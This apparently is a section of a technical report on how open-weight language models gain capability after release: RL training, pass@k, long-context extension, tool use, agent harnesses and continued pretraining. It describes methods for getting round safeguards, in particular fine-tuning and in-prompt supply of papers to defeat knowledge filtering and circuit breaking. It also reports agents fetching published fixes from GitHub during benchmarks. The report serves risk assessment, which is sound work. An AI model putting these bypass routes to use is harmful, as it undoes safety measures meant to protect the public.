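The most important result for a release decision is that, more than a year after release, older weights could still nearly match newer ones at a skill few people were testing in 2024. SWE-Master started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which Alibaba published in late 2024, and reached 61.4% in February 2026. According to *SWE-TRACE* (2026), extra computing at answer time raised that to 70.8%. SWE-TRACE's own model, built on the newer Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 63.5% without extra computing and 71.2% with it, under similar conditions.

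A small team can carry out such runs. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that a GRPO run on a 9B model took 168 to 401 GPU-hours, or roughly one to two days on a single machine with eight GPUs. It also reports that an agent can pass two tasks in SWE-bench Verified without changing anything, so small differences in these scores are weak evidence of a difference in capability.

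### Why Qwen gained more than Llama

Most early successes started from Qwen models. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B the same GRPO training in mathematics. Qwen's answers gradually grew longer and its scores rose substantially. Llama tended to write a final answer straight away and then repeat itself until it hit the length limit. Its scores barely rose, and fell on GSM8K.

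The researchers suspected that pretraining was the cause, so they pretrained Llama further on 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages, and then on another 20 billion that included long reasoning traces. This raised its MATH-500 score from 7.4% to 25.8% before any RL, and after RL it performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. One public collection of mathematical pages greatly improved the later RL results, while another hardly helped.

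In one experiment, two versions of Llama, one given 70 billion tokens of extra training and the other 100 billion, scored about the same on ordinary tests before RL, but the one with 100 billion did better afterward. This should concern anyone who tests base models.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to improve models from two other open families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

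Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from something already in the model's weights. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which in their account favours the kinds of answers the model already tends to produce. For example, Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code without running it, and the share of its answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90% under random rewards.

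*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two rival explanations for why Qwen improves when trained with random rewards. The first is contamination, meaning that Qwen's training data already included the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer exam. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that training with random rewards switches Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The second explanation is that strong models in general respond to random rewards, and that Qwen happened to be strong.

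Newer work suggests that this also happens in models other than Qwen. For *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens, kept the instruction to solve a problem step by step, and set the reward by coin toss. An OLMo 2 checkpoint's score on real problems it had not trained on rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper proposes random-reward training as a probe for dormant ability, and a developer could run it before release without an answer key.

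The difference between the families therefore seems to come mainly from which abilities pretraining left ready to use. OctoThinker showed that this difference isn't a fixed property of Llama, but Llama first needed further training to supply the practice it had missed.

### What pass@k reveals

The dispute over a ceiling turns on repeated sampling. If a model writes *n* answers to a problem and *c* of them are right, the standard estimate of its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

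pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For a problem that the model gets right 3 times in 256, pass@1 is 1.2%, pass@64 is 58% and pass@256 is 100%. The average over all problems is the model's score.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the easier one in 20% of attempts and the harder one in 2%. Its pass@1 is 11%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. After RLVR, the model solves the easier problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the harder one. Its pass@1 rises to 45% because it is much more reliable on the easier problem, but its pass@256 falls to 50% because it can no longer solve the harder one.

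Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The table tracks one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition questions, and tested it on those problems, 821 others from Omni-MATH, and MATH-500. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in percent.

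| Training steps | Omni-MATH, training problems | Omni-MATH, other problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Almost all of the useful gain came in the first 150 steps, and pass@256 had hardly changed by then. After that, the model kept improving on its training problems but not much on others, and its coverage fell. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from training too long on too few problems.

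The same pattern appears in individual problems. With up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, while an RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, a different trained model lost four that its starting model could solve and gained one.

Lucky guesses could explain part of this. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the 12 problems that looked guessable and got similar curves. They also read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems and found at least one sound argument for five of the six they could judge, though that is a tiny sample. The programming results are better evidence, because a guess will almost never pass a set of tests.

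The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it might have generated them. The choice of algorithm made little difference. With each of the six tested, the trained model's single-attempt score was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model beat its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests that distillation gave it methods the base lacked.

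For someone who can easily check answers, the original model with 256 attempts was already more capable than the RL-trained version. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mainly helps people who can't check answers or who get only one attempt.

### When training goes past the base model

Other researchers report that RL can extend what a model can solve. ProRL (2025) reports that, after much longer training than usual, a model solved problems that its starting model had never solved. The starting model might still have solved them with more attempts. A model that fails 256 times out of 256 could have a true success rate of about 1%, and RLVR can learn from rare successes if it samples enough to find them.

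The clearest comparison comes from Cai and colleagues, who worked with five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. They sampled each model 256 times per problem to find the limit of its ability, then picked ten problems the model rarely solved and ten just out of its reach. A teacher model wrote structured solutions to these problems, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them before running ordinary GRPO. After three rounds, pass@256 had risen by 9.8 percentage points on average. Ordinary RLVR without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

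The teacher solves the zero-advantage problem by getting the model to succeed occasionally, so that rewards differ within the group and RL has something to reinforce. This took very little help, only twenty problems a round, so a ceiling on RLVR alone is weak evidence of a ceiling on RLVR preceded by a little distillation.

The loss of coverage also looks avoidable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the loss occurs mostly on problems the base model rarely solves, and that keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems preserves the rare solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 improved coverage slightly.

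In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied what RLVR changes in a model. The training had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain on its own.

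So the base model could write nearly all of a good solution and needed help at a few turning points, which supports the view that RLVR mostly elicits abilities the model already has. But the researchers also tried a sampling method that favours the base model's likelier answers and uses no trained model. It added two to four points on the easier MATH-500 and gave no consistent gain on AIME, so an ability can be in the weights and still be hard to elicit without training.

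The results divide along a few conditions. RLVR stays near the base model's limit when it runs for a short time, on a narrow set of problems, with few samples each and no outside help. It goes further with longer training, with more care to keep the model's answers varied, and above all with a teacher. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. (The limit in question also differs from the capability boundary described earlier, which compares the scores of many models.)

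### Facts that the weights lack

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how long a gap in a model's knowledge lasts when somebody tries to fill it.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed text related to biological threats. A program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and kept some of them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power of training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

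They measured the missing knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The test is flawed, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. To correct for this, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

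The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning each one on scientific papers about the filtered subjects for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models still scored low on the missing knowledge. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid one of the better ones, called circuit breaking, but left the filtered models unchanged.

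Resistance to 305 million tokens is impressive for a defence, but the attack was small by the standards of pretraining, at about 0.06% of the text the models had already been trained on. The researchers also kept the models modest on purpose, and stopped improving their recipe once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original WMDP-Bio questions. A larger model might learn more from the same papers, and the experiment can't show how much more.

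Supplying the missing information in the prompt bypassed the filter with far fewer resources. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well because, although they lacked the facts themselves, they could use those in the summaries. Adding circuit breaking made the models bad at using the summaries, but none of the defences the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

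O'Brien and colleagues reply, fairly, that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model adds less. This argument holds better for a single fact on one page than for work that requires finding thirty papers and noticing which two contradict each other.

### What kind of ceiling, and for whom

For a short task with a checkable answer, a developer can estimate what RLVR alone might achieve by removing the model's refusals, sampling several hundred answers to each question, and counting a question as solvable if at least one answer is right. In Yue and colleagues' runs, this estimate would have been well above what training achieved, since pass@1 after training stayed far below the base model's pass@256.

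A developer's estimate of how much reinforcement learning can improve its released model applies only if nobody also trains the model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anyone can do that once a stronger open model is available to download, so the estimate is most useful for the strongest open model of its day and goes out of date when someone publishes a better one. It may go out of date sooner if people train the model on the outputs of a stronger closed model.

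Long tasks are a harder case, even without a teacher. If an attack needs twenty correct steps in a row and the model gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts, and an evaluator who samples it 256 times will almost certainly see no successes. If RL on the separate steps raises each to 95%, the whole attack succeeds 36% of the time. That improvement requires no ability the base model lacked. An evaluator therefore needs to test the steps as well as the whole, particularly in hacking, where a program can often check the result of each step.

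Missing knowledge is the firmest limit tested here. It would slow down someone with a couple of graphics processors, a folder of papers and no search tool, but it would do much less against someone who can give the model the right paper. *Deep Ignorance* did not test what an organization could do by resuming pretraining on billions of tokens. In biology, the missing knowledge protects most where the useful information is unpublished or hard to recognize, because the attacker then has nothing to give the model.

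## Adding images, long inputs and tools to finished models

How much missing knowledge an attacker can supply in a prompt depends on what input the model accepts. When the LLaMA weights leaked in March 2023, the models accepted only text, up to 2,048 tokens at a time, or about three printed pages. By the end of June, researchers and hobbyists had adapted LLaMA derivatives to accept images, extended the input limit to 32,768 tokens and trained the models to call other software. Scores on short text questions would have reflected almost none of these gains, and some of those scores fell.

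### A picture as a row of tokens

A language model first converts each token into a long list of numbers. An image encoder, a separate network trained on pictures, also produces lists of numbers, but in a different format. A translator between the two formats lets the language model process a picture as if it were a series of extra words.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used a single matrix as the translator:

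*H* = *W* · *Z*,

where *Z* is the encoder's output for the picture, *W* is the trained matrix (the projection), and each list in *H* has the same length as the lists that stand for words. Their model, LLaVA, joined OpenAI's CLIP encoder to Vicuna. They trained it on eight graphics processors in two stages:

1. They showed it 595,000 pictures with captions and trained only *W*, leaving the encoder and Vicuna frozen. As with ControlNet, the original weights didn't change.
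2. They trained *W* and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about pictures. The encoder stayed frozen.

A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the training examples for the second stage. The researchers gave it captions and object coordinates, and asked it to write as though it were looking at the image. A model can therefore help train another to handle a type of input that it can't process itself.

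On 90 questions about 30 pictures, LLaVA earned 85.1% of the score given to text-only GPT-4, which worked from accurate written descriptions. Without the second training stage, LLaVA earned 21.5%. The judge was also text-only GPT-4, so these figures measure how helpful the answers were more than how well LLaVA saw the pictures. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with an answer key, LLaVA scored 90.9% after training on the test's own practice questions, close to the best published result of 91.7%. But GPT-4 scored 82.7% without seeing any of the pictures, so many of the questions can be answered without them.

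When shown a picture of a fridge that held yoghurt and strawberries, LLaVA wrongly confirmed that there was strawberry yoghurt. Liu and colleagues also point out that the model would need higher-resolution images to read the brand on a yoghurt pot.

Other teams reused the design on later models. According to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), LLaVA-1.5 starts from the Vicuna version built on Llama 2 and uses a two-layer translator and 665,000 training examples. *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?* (2025) applied the design to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tried using only captions and ordinary text instructions, without the second stage's picture-based instructions. If that works well, anyone with captioned pictures has most of the data they need.

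Adding image input to a model is most likely to lead to harm by helping people who can't describe their problem in words. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which detail matters, but can photograph the dish and ask what went wrong. Tests made of typed questions don't measure this help, because the questions already describe the situation correctly. A model that reads screenshots can also operate programs that have no text interface. Both routes to harm are plausible, but neither has been measured. Image input also doesn't add knowledge of the subject, so a small model that can't diagnose a failed experiment from a good written description is unlikely to do it from a photograph.

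### Fitting a longer text into the trained range

A model's context window is the number of tokens it can handle at once. Extending the window requires adjusting how the model represents word order.

LLaMA and most later open models use rotary position encoding. The model represents each token with many pairs of numbers, and each pair works like the hand of a clock. The model turns every hand by an angle proportional to the token's position. When it compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, so the result reflects how far apart the tokens are.

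In LLaMA 7B, the fastest hand completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. Over the 2,048 tokens of a training text, the slowest hand turns only about 14 degrees. Between two tokens 10,000 positions apart, it would turn 66 degrees, an angle that never occurred for that hand in training.

*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that LLaMA 7B's perplexity on books rose from 7.2 with inputs of 2,048 tokens to more than 1,000 with inputs of 4,096. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and a perplexity of 7 means that the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

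Their remedy, Position Interpolation, changes one line of arithmetic. If *L* is the old window and *L*′ the new one, the model treats position *m* as

*m* × *L* / *L*′.

Position interpolation extends a model's context from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens by dividing every position by 16. Token 32,000 gets position 2,000, which is within the trained range, and token 100 gets position 6.25. The model was not trained on fractional positions, but the angles that encode them lie between angles it was trained on, so a short period of fine-tuning is enough for it to adjust.

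Chen and colleagues at Meta fine-tuned a model for 1,000 steps. Its perplexity on books then fell steadily as the text grew longer, to 6.77 at the full 32,768 tokens, so the model was using the extra text. After only 200 steps it could retrieve a five-digit number from anywhere in the window, although the researchers counted a distance as covered if the model succeeded in at least a fifth of its attempts.

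They also tried the obvious alternative, fine-tuning on longer texts without rescaling. After 10,000 steps, the usable window had grown only from 2,048 tokens to 2,560. An evaluator who had run that experiment when LLaMA came out would have concluded that the window was practically fixed, but rescaling extended it much further within four months.

Rescaling makes the model worse at some tasks because it squeezes neighbouring tokens together. The 7B model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, dropped from 76.1% to 64.7%.

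Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, reduced the damage by treating the hands differently. The fast hands tell the model which word comes next to which, and they have already been through every angle many times in training, so YaRN leaves them alone. It slows only the hands that would otherwise reach new angles. For a hand with speed θ and a window *s* times longer, the new speed is

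θ′ = (1 − *γ*) · θ/*s* + *γ* · θ,

where *γ* is 1 for hands that make more than 32 turns within the old window, 0 for those that make less than one, and in between for the rest. YaRN also slightly sharpens how the model concentrates on particular tokens.

Peng and colleagues used this method to extend Llama 2's context window from 4,096 tokens to about 128,000 in 600 training steps. Training the 7B model this way took 384 processor-hours. The model worked at 128,000 tokens even though they trained it only on segments of 64,000.

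Much of this came from hobbyists. Someone with the username kaiokendev found the rescaling trick at about the same time as Meta's researchers, and an early version of YaRN's idea appeared in a Reddit post. Another Reddit post described a variant that more than doubles the window without training. Meta then used these ideas in Code Llama, and Alibaba used them in the first Qwen. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 use YaRN.

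### Windows of a million tokens

By 2025 the same approach could extend a model's window enough to hold several long books. Xu, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *From 128K to 4M*, started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and produced versions with windows of one, two and four million tokens. Each needed a billion tokens of further pretraining, which took between 5 and 13 hours on 256 processors, and then half an hour of instruction tuning.

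| Model | Window before and after (tokens) | Further training | Score on a short test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, Chen and colleagues | 2,048 → 32,768 | 1,000 steps | BoolQ 76.1 → 64.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, Peng and colleagues | 4,096 → about 128,000 | 600 steps | MMLU 43.8 → 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Xu and colleagues | about 128,000 → 1 million | 1 billion tokens, then 100,000 short instruction examples | MMLU 64.8 → 67.0 |

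The small rise in the last row probably comes from the new instruction data, not from the longer window.

Xu and colleagues' training instructions were all shorter than 8,000 tokens. *Scaling Instruction-Tuned LLMs to Million-Token Contexts via Hierarchical Synthetic Data Generation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also describes an extension to a million tokens, but with long training examples, which were generated artificially because hardly any real ones exist. Developers have begun to extend their models to longer inputs themselves, which leaves newer models less room to gain after release. The *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) describes million-token versions of two Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba published in January 2025, and DeepSeek extended V3 to 128,000 tokens as part of its own training.

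A long context window matters most to a release decision when the model's training data was filtered. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use a summary in the prompt, but someone had to know which summary was relevant. With a million-token window, a user can paste in a whole folder of papers instead of choosing among them. Thirty papers of 10,000 tokens each come to 300,000 tokens, which is too many for the original Llama 3.1 but well within the extended version's limit. A test with short prompts wouldn't cover this kind of use.

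However, the extended models used their longer windows poorly. Xu and colleagues' models always found a number hidden in inputs of up to four million tokens, wherever it was placed. But on LV-Eval, which tests models with questions about long documents, including some questions that require combining separate facts, the million-token version scored only 27.0 out of 100 on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, against 23.3 for the original. The four-million-token version did slightly worse than the two-million-token one on both realistic tests. An 8B model given thirty papers could therefore probably find a named reagent, but would probably miss a contradiction between two of the papers. A larger model may do better, but Xu and colleagues did not test one. They also acknowledge that they did no safety training on the extended models.

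### Training models to call software

A model uses a tool by writing a command in a fixed format. A program then runs the command and returns the result as text. A language model can write such commands without any change to its design, but in 2023 most open models wrote them badly.

In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model to write API calls. They reported that it outperformed GPT-4 on a test they had built from three public collections of machine-learning models. With a search program that fetched current documentation, Gorilla could also handle APIs that had changed since its training. *ToolLLM* (2023) covered a broader range of tools, collecting 16,464 real APIs from RapidAPI, an API marketplace, and using 469,585 actual calls to build the training data. The resulting LLaMA derivative could use APIs that were not in its training data and performed about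 as well as ChatGPT, according to *TPTU-v2* (2023). Because a model can learn to use unfamiliar APIs, evaluators can't list in advance all the tools it will be able to use.

These derivatives learned by copying recorded tool calls. By 2025, developers were instead using reinforcement learning to teach models to search and to run code. Examples include Wallace and colleagues' attack on gpt-oss and the coding agents of 2026.

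Tools change the kind of harm a model can cause. A text-only test measures what a model can tell someone, who then has to act on it. An agent with a terminal can scan a network, read the error message, correct its command and try again without supervision.

### Agent programs around unchanged weights

An agent program, or harness, is the software around a model. It supplies the standing instructions, offers the tools, returns their output to the model and trims the history when it grows too long. People often replace these programs, and a new one works with old weights as soon as it is released. Nobody has to upload a derivative model, so counting derivatives on Hugging Face misses capability gained this way.

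In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three agent programs on SWE-bench Verified. The open-weight Qwen3.8-27B solved 70.1% of 445 tasks in OpenCode and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line as a tool. OpenCode's score was probably lower because some of the model's responses hit a length limit and OpenCode did not let it continue them.

Both programs were current in September 2026, so those nine points don't measure progress over time. Liu and Han cite a study that does, by running one fixed model in 35 successive releases of the same agent program. Scores did not rise significantly, and token use nearly doubled. In Liu and Han's own experiments, no program was best for every model. Switching programs changed the outcome on about 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and rerunning the same program changed about the same share. *SWE-Bench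 Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that for open-weight models the choice of program affected cost more than accuracy.

Tuning an agent program to one model and one kind of task can raise the model's success rate without changing its weights. In *HarnessX* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly rewrote the agent program around other models. On ALFWorld, a set of household chores in a text simulation, the success rate rose by 44 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 21 for the stronger GPT-5.4. *Raven* (2026) reports gains for a frozen Qwen3.6-27B on all seven benchmarks tried. It used tasks kept out of the tuning, so it is better evidence than *HarnessX* that the improvement is real, although the gain on SWE-bench Verified rested on only 26 tasks and could be chance.

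Such tuning lets a later, stronger model improve an old one without training, so the developer faces the same forecasting problem as with distillation. The gains may be narrow, though narrow gains would suit an attacker with one purpose. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tuned a program on three system-optimization tasks. Half of the gain carried over to other system-optimization tasks, and none clearly carried over to unrelated tasks.

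An evaluator can also miss ability when the agent program running the model is poorly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite one agent program that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. They also cite a finding that models fine-tuned on one agent program's records lose up to 29 points in another, so these models need testing in the program they were trained for.

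Internet access can instead inflate scores. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, and the researchers discarded those runs. That was right for measuring programming skill, but a measure of danger should also count what agents can download, because an exploit found online is as useful to an attacker as one the agent invents.

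Performance still depends mostly on the model's weights. On the 45 hardest tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved between 10 and 15 whichever program it ran in, while Claude Opus 5.5 always solved at least 36. *CoTrace* (2026) cites work in which tuned programs recovered a large part of frontier performance for small models, so the gap between small and frontier models may be narrower on tasks where small models fail because they handle tools badly. A better program helps little when they fail because they can't work out the solution.

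## Further large-scale training by companies and state-linked groups

When a model fails because its weights lack the relevant knowledge, a better agent program won't help much, and a few thousand fine-tuning examples may not either. An organization with enough computing power can instead continue the model's pretraining. Like the original run, continued pretraining trains the model to predict the next token of ordinary documents. It differs from fine-tuning mainly in scale. Alpaca's fine-tuning data contained 4.4 million tokens and DeepSeek's distillation data contained about 4.3 billion, while the runs described here used between 50 billion and a trillion.

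Scale matters most for teaching a model facts, because tens of billions of tokens on one subject repeat its facts many times in different contexts, while a small fine-tuning set may mention a fact only once.

During further training, a model can lose abilities that the new text doesn't exercise. Nothing in the training objective preserves those abilities, and training can overwrite the weights they depend on. Developers usually mix in some general text to limit the loss.

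### Code Llama and Llemma

Meta pretrained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, of which 80 billion were code. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta then trained it on another 500 billion tokens, or a trillion for the largest model. The new data was 85% code, 8% text about code and 7% general text. Meta kept Llama 2's learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, because it worked better than the lower rates typically used in fine-tuning.

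In *Llemma*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) continued training Code Llama on mathematical papers, web pages and code. They were mostly at universities and had no access to Meta's training data.

For a model of fixed size, compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the third column of the table also approximates the share of earlier compute.

| Derivative | Tokens added | Share of earlier training | Test | Score before and after (%) |
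|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 500 billion | 25% | HumanEval | 12.2 → 33.5 |
| Code Llama 34B | 500 billion | 25% | HumanEval | 22.6 → 48.8 |
| Code Llama 70B | 1 trillion | 50% | HumanEval | 30.5 → 53.0 |
| Llemma 7B | 200 billion | 8% | MATH | 4.5 → 18.0 |
| Llemma 34B | 50 billion | 2% | MATH | 12.2 → 25.0 |

Newer models have long surpassed these scores, but the gains were large relative to the compute used. Code Llama 7B slightly outscored Llama 2 70B, a model ten times its size. The further training that produced Llemma 34B doubled the starting model's MATH score and used about 2% as much compute as that model's earlier training. It took 47,000 processor-hours, or about eight days on 256 processors.

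Results from repeated sampling suggest that Code Llama gained abilities that prompting alone probably could not have drawn out of Llama 2. Given 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem, Llama 2 7B solved 44.4% of the problems and Code Llama 7B solved 85.9%. By contrast, in Yue and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) either lowered models' scores over many attempts or left them unchanged.

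Part of Llemma's gain over Code Llama could be had without further training, by letting Code Llama write and run Python. With Python, Code Llama 34B scored 23.5% on MATH, almost as much as Llemma 34B scored without it. On GSM8K it scored slightly higher than Llemma, 52.7% against 51.5%. Llemma's lead on MATH was 13 points when neither model had Python and less than 4 when both did. An evaluator who had tested Code Llama with a Python interpreter would have been much less surprised by Llemma's scores.

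Azerbayev and colleagues' results also show signs of forgetting. Code Llama 7B scored 25.1% on the science and mathematics parts of MMLU, down from Llama 2 7B's 29.9%. On 32 SAT questions it scored 9.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. They attribute scores this low mostly to reasoning that never reached a valid answer, so the model's ability to finish an answer may have declined more than its knowledge of science. Llemma 7B scored 37.7% on the MMLU parts and 53.1% on the SAT questions.

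To measure how much starting from Llama 2's weights helped, Meta also trained an identical 7B model from scratch on the same 500 billion tokens. By the end, that model predicted text only as well as Code Llama had about halfway through its own training, a difference of roughly 240 billion tokens, and the gap was still growing.

### NVIDIA's Llama derivatives

*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes a larger effort by NVIDIA, which made three models, Nano, Super and Ultra, from Llama 3.1 and 3.3. To make Super and Ultra run faster, NVIDIA first removed or shrank parts of the original networks. This cut Llama 3.3 from 70 billion parameters to 49 billion for Super, and Llama 3.1 from 405 billion to 253 billion for Ultra.

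Cutting parts out of a network makes it perform worse, so NVIDIA trained both models further to recover what was lost. Super received 40 billion tokens of distillation, and Ultra received 65 billion tokens of distillation and 88 billion of continued pretraining. Before any training on reasoning, Ultra scored 88.1% on MMLU, a test of knowledge, close to the 405B model's 88.6%. It scored higher than that model on MATH-500, with 80.4% against 69.6%, and on a test of long inputs.

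NVIDIA then fine-tuned all three on 33 million examples, about 3.9 million of them with reasoning traces. The next table compares the resulting models with Meta's instruction-tuned models and with the derivatives DeepSeek made from Llama weights in January 2025.

| Test (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek's 8B derivative | Nano, 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek's 70B derivative | Super, 49B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
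| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 50.4 | 61.3 | 25.8 | 70.0 | 67.5 |
| MATH-500 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 95.4 | 73.8 | 94.5 | 96.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 25.3 | 49.0 | 54.1 | 50.5 | 65.2 | 66.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 11.8 | 39.6 | 46.6 | not given | 57.5 | 45.5 |
| IFEval | 81.8 | 73.4 | 79.3 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 89.2 |

Within months of DeepSeek's release, NVIDIA had raised the 8B model's score by another 5 to 11 points on each of the first four tests. That is a much smaller step than DeepSeek's, and at the larger size the two companies' results are mixed. (NVIDIA also picked which saved versions to publish partly by their scores on some of these tests, which flatters the results a little.)

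The last row shows forgetting again, this time from fine-tuning. After training on reasoning, Super's IFEval score fell to 81.9%, ten points below that of the Llama model it came from. A reinforcement learning run of fewer than 120 steps, followed by training on human preferences, recovered most of the loss. A test that stops after the main training may therefore record damage that a competent team would repair.

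Only Ultra got reinforcement learning for reasoning, because small trials suggested that smaller models gain more from distillation. This training took about 140,000 processor-hours, or ten days on 576 processors. Distillation had brought Ultra close to its teacher, R1, and this last stage raised its score above R1's on GPQA Diamond.

### Coding models built on Chinese weights

Cursor, an American company that sells a programming assistant, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued the pretraining on data that was mostly code, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

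The score on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work, rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. That put Composer 2 above Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2%) and just below GPT-5.4 (63.9%), both leading closed models at the time. But Cursor wrote the test and trained Composer 2 in the agent program used to run it, so the gain probably overstates the general improvement.

Public tests show smaller gains. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Composer 2 scored 61.7%, while Kimi scored 47.3% in Cursor's program and 50.8% by Moonshot's own figures. On the multilingual version of SWE-bench, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, while Kimi scored 65.1% when Cursor ran it and 73.0% when Moonshot did. Cursor's training may therefore have improved the SWE-bench result almost entirely by fitting the model to Cursor's own software.

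The report adds one result to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning can exceed the base model's limits. Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose during training. Cursor did continued pretraining first, used varied tasks, and never trained on the same prompt twice. Any of these could explain why the usual narrowing did not appear.

Prime Intellect, another American company, skipped continued pretraining. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes how Prime Intellect took GLM-4.5-Air, a base model from the Chinese company Zhipu, fine-tuned it partly on traces from a later version of R1, and then applied reinforcement learning. The work used 512 processors for two months, including trial runs. Prime Intellect also published its training software and its task environments, which cover mathematics, programming, science, logic, web research and software repair.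 A later team could use these to train other models instead of building its own.

### One set of weights over a year

DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, reports that it was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek released R1, built on the same base, in January 2025. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) dates another version, V3-0324, to March 2025, and V3.2 followed that December. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), citing DeepSeek's documentation, reports that V3-0324 applied new post-training to the V3 base and that V3.2 was developed from that base through continued training, with no separate pretraining run.

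The V3.2 scores below come from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and the others from DeepSeek's R1 paper.

| Test (%) | V3, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 71.5 | 82.4 |
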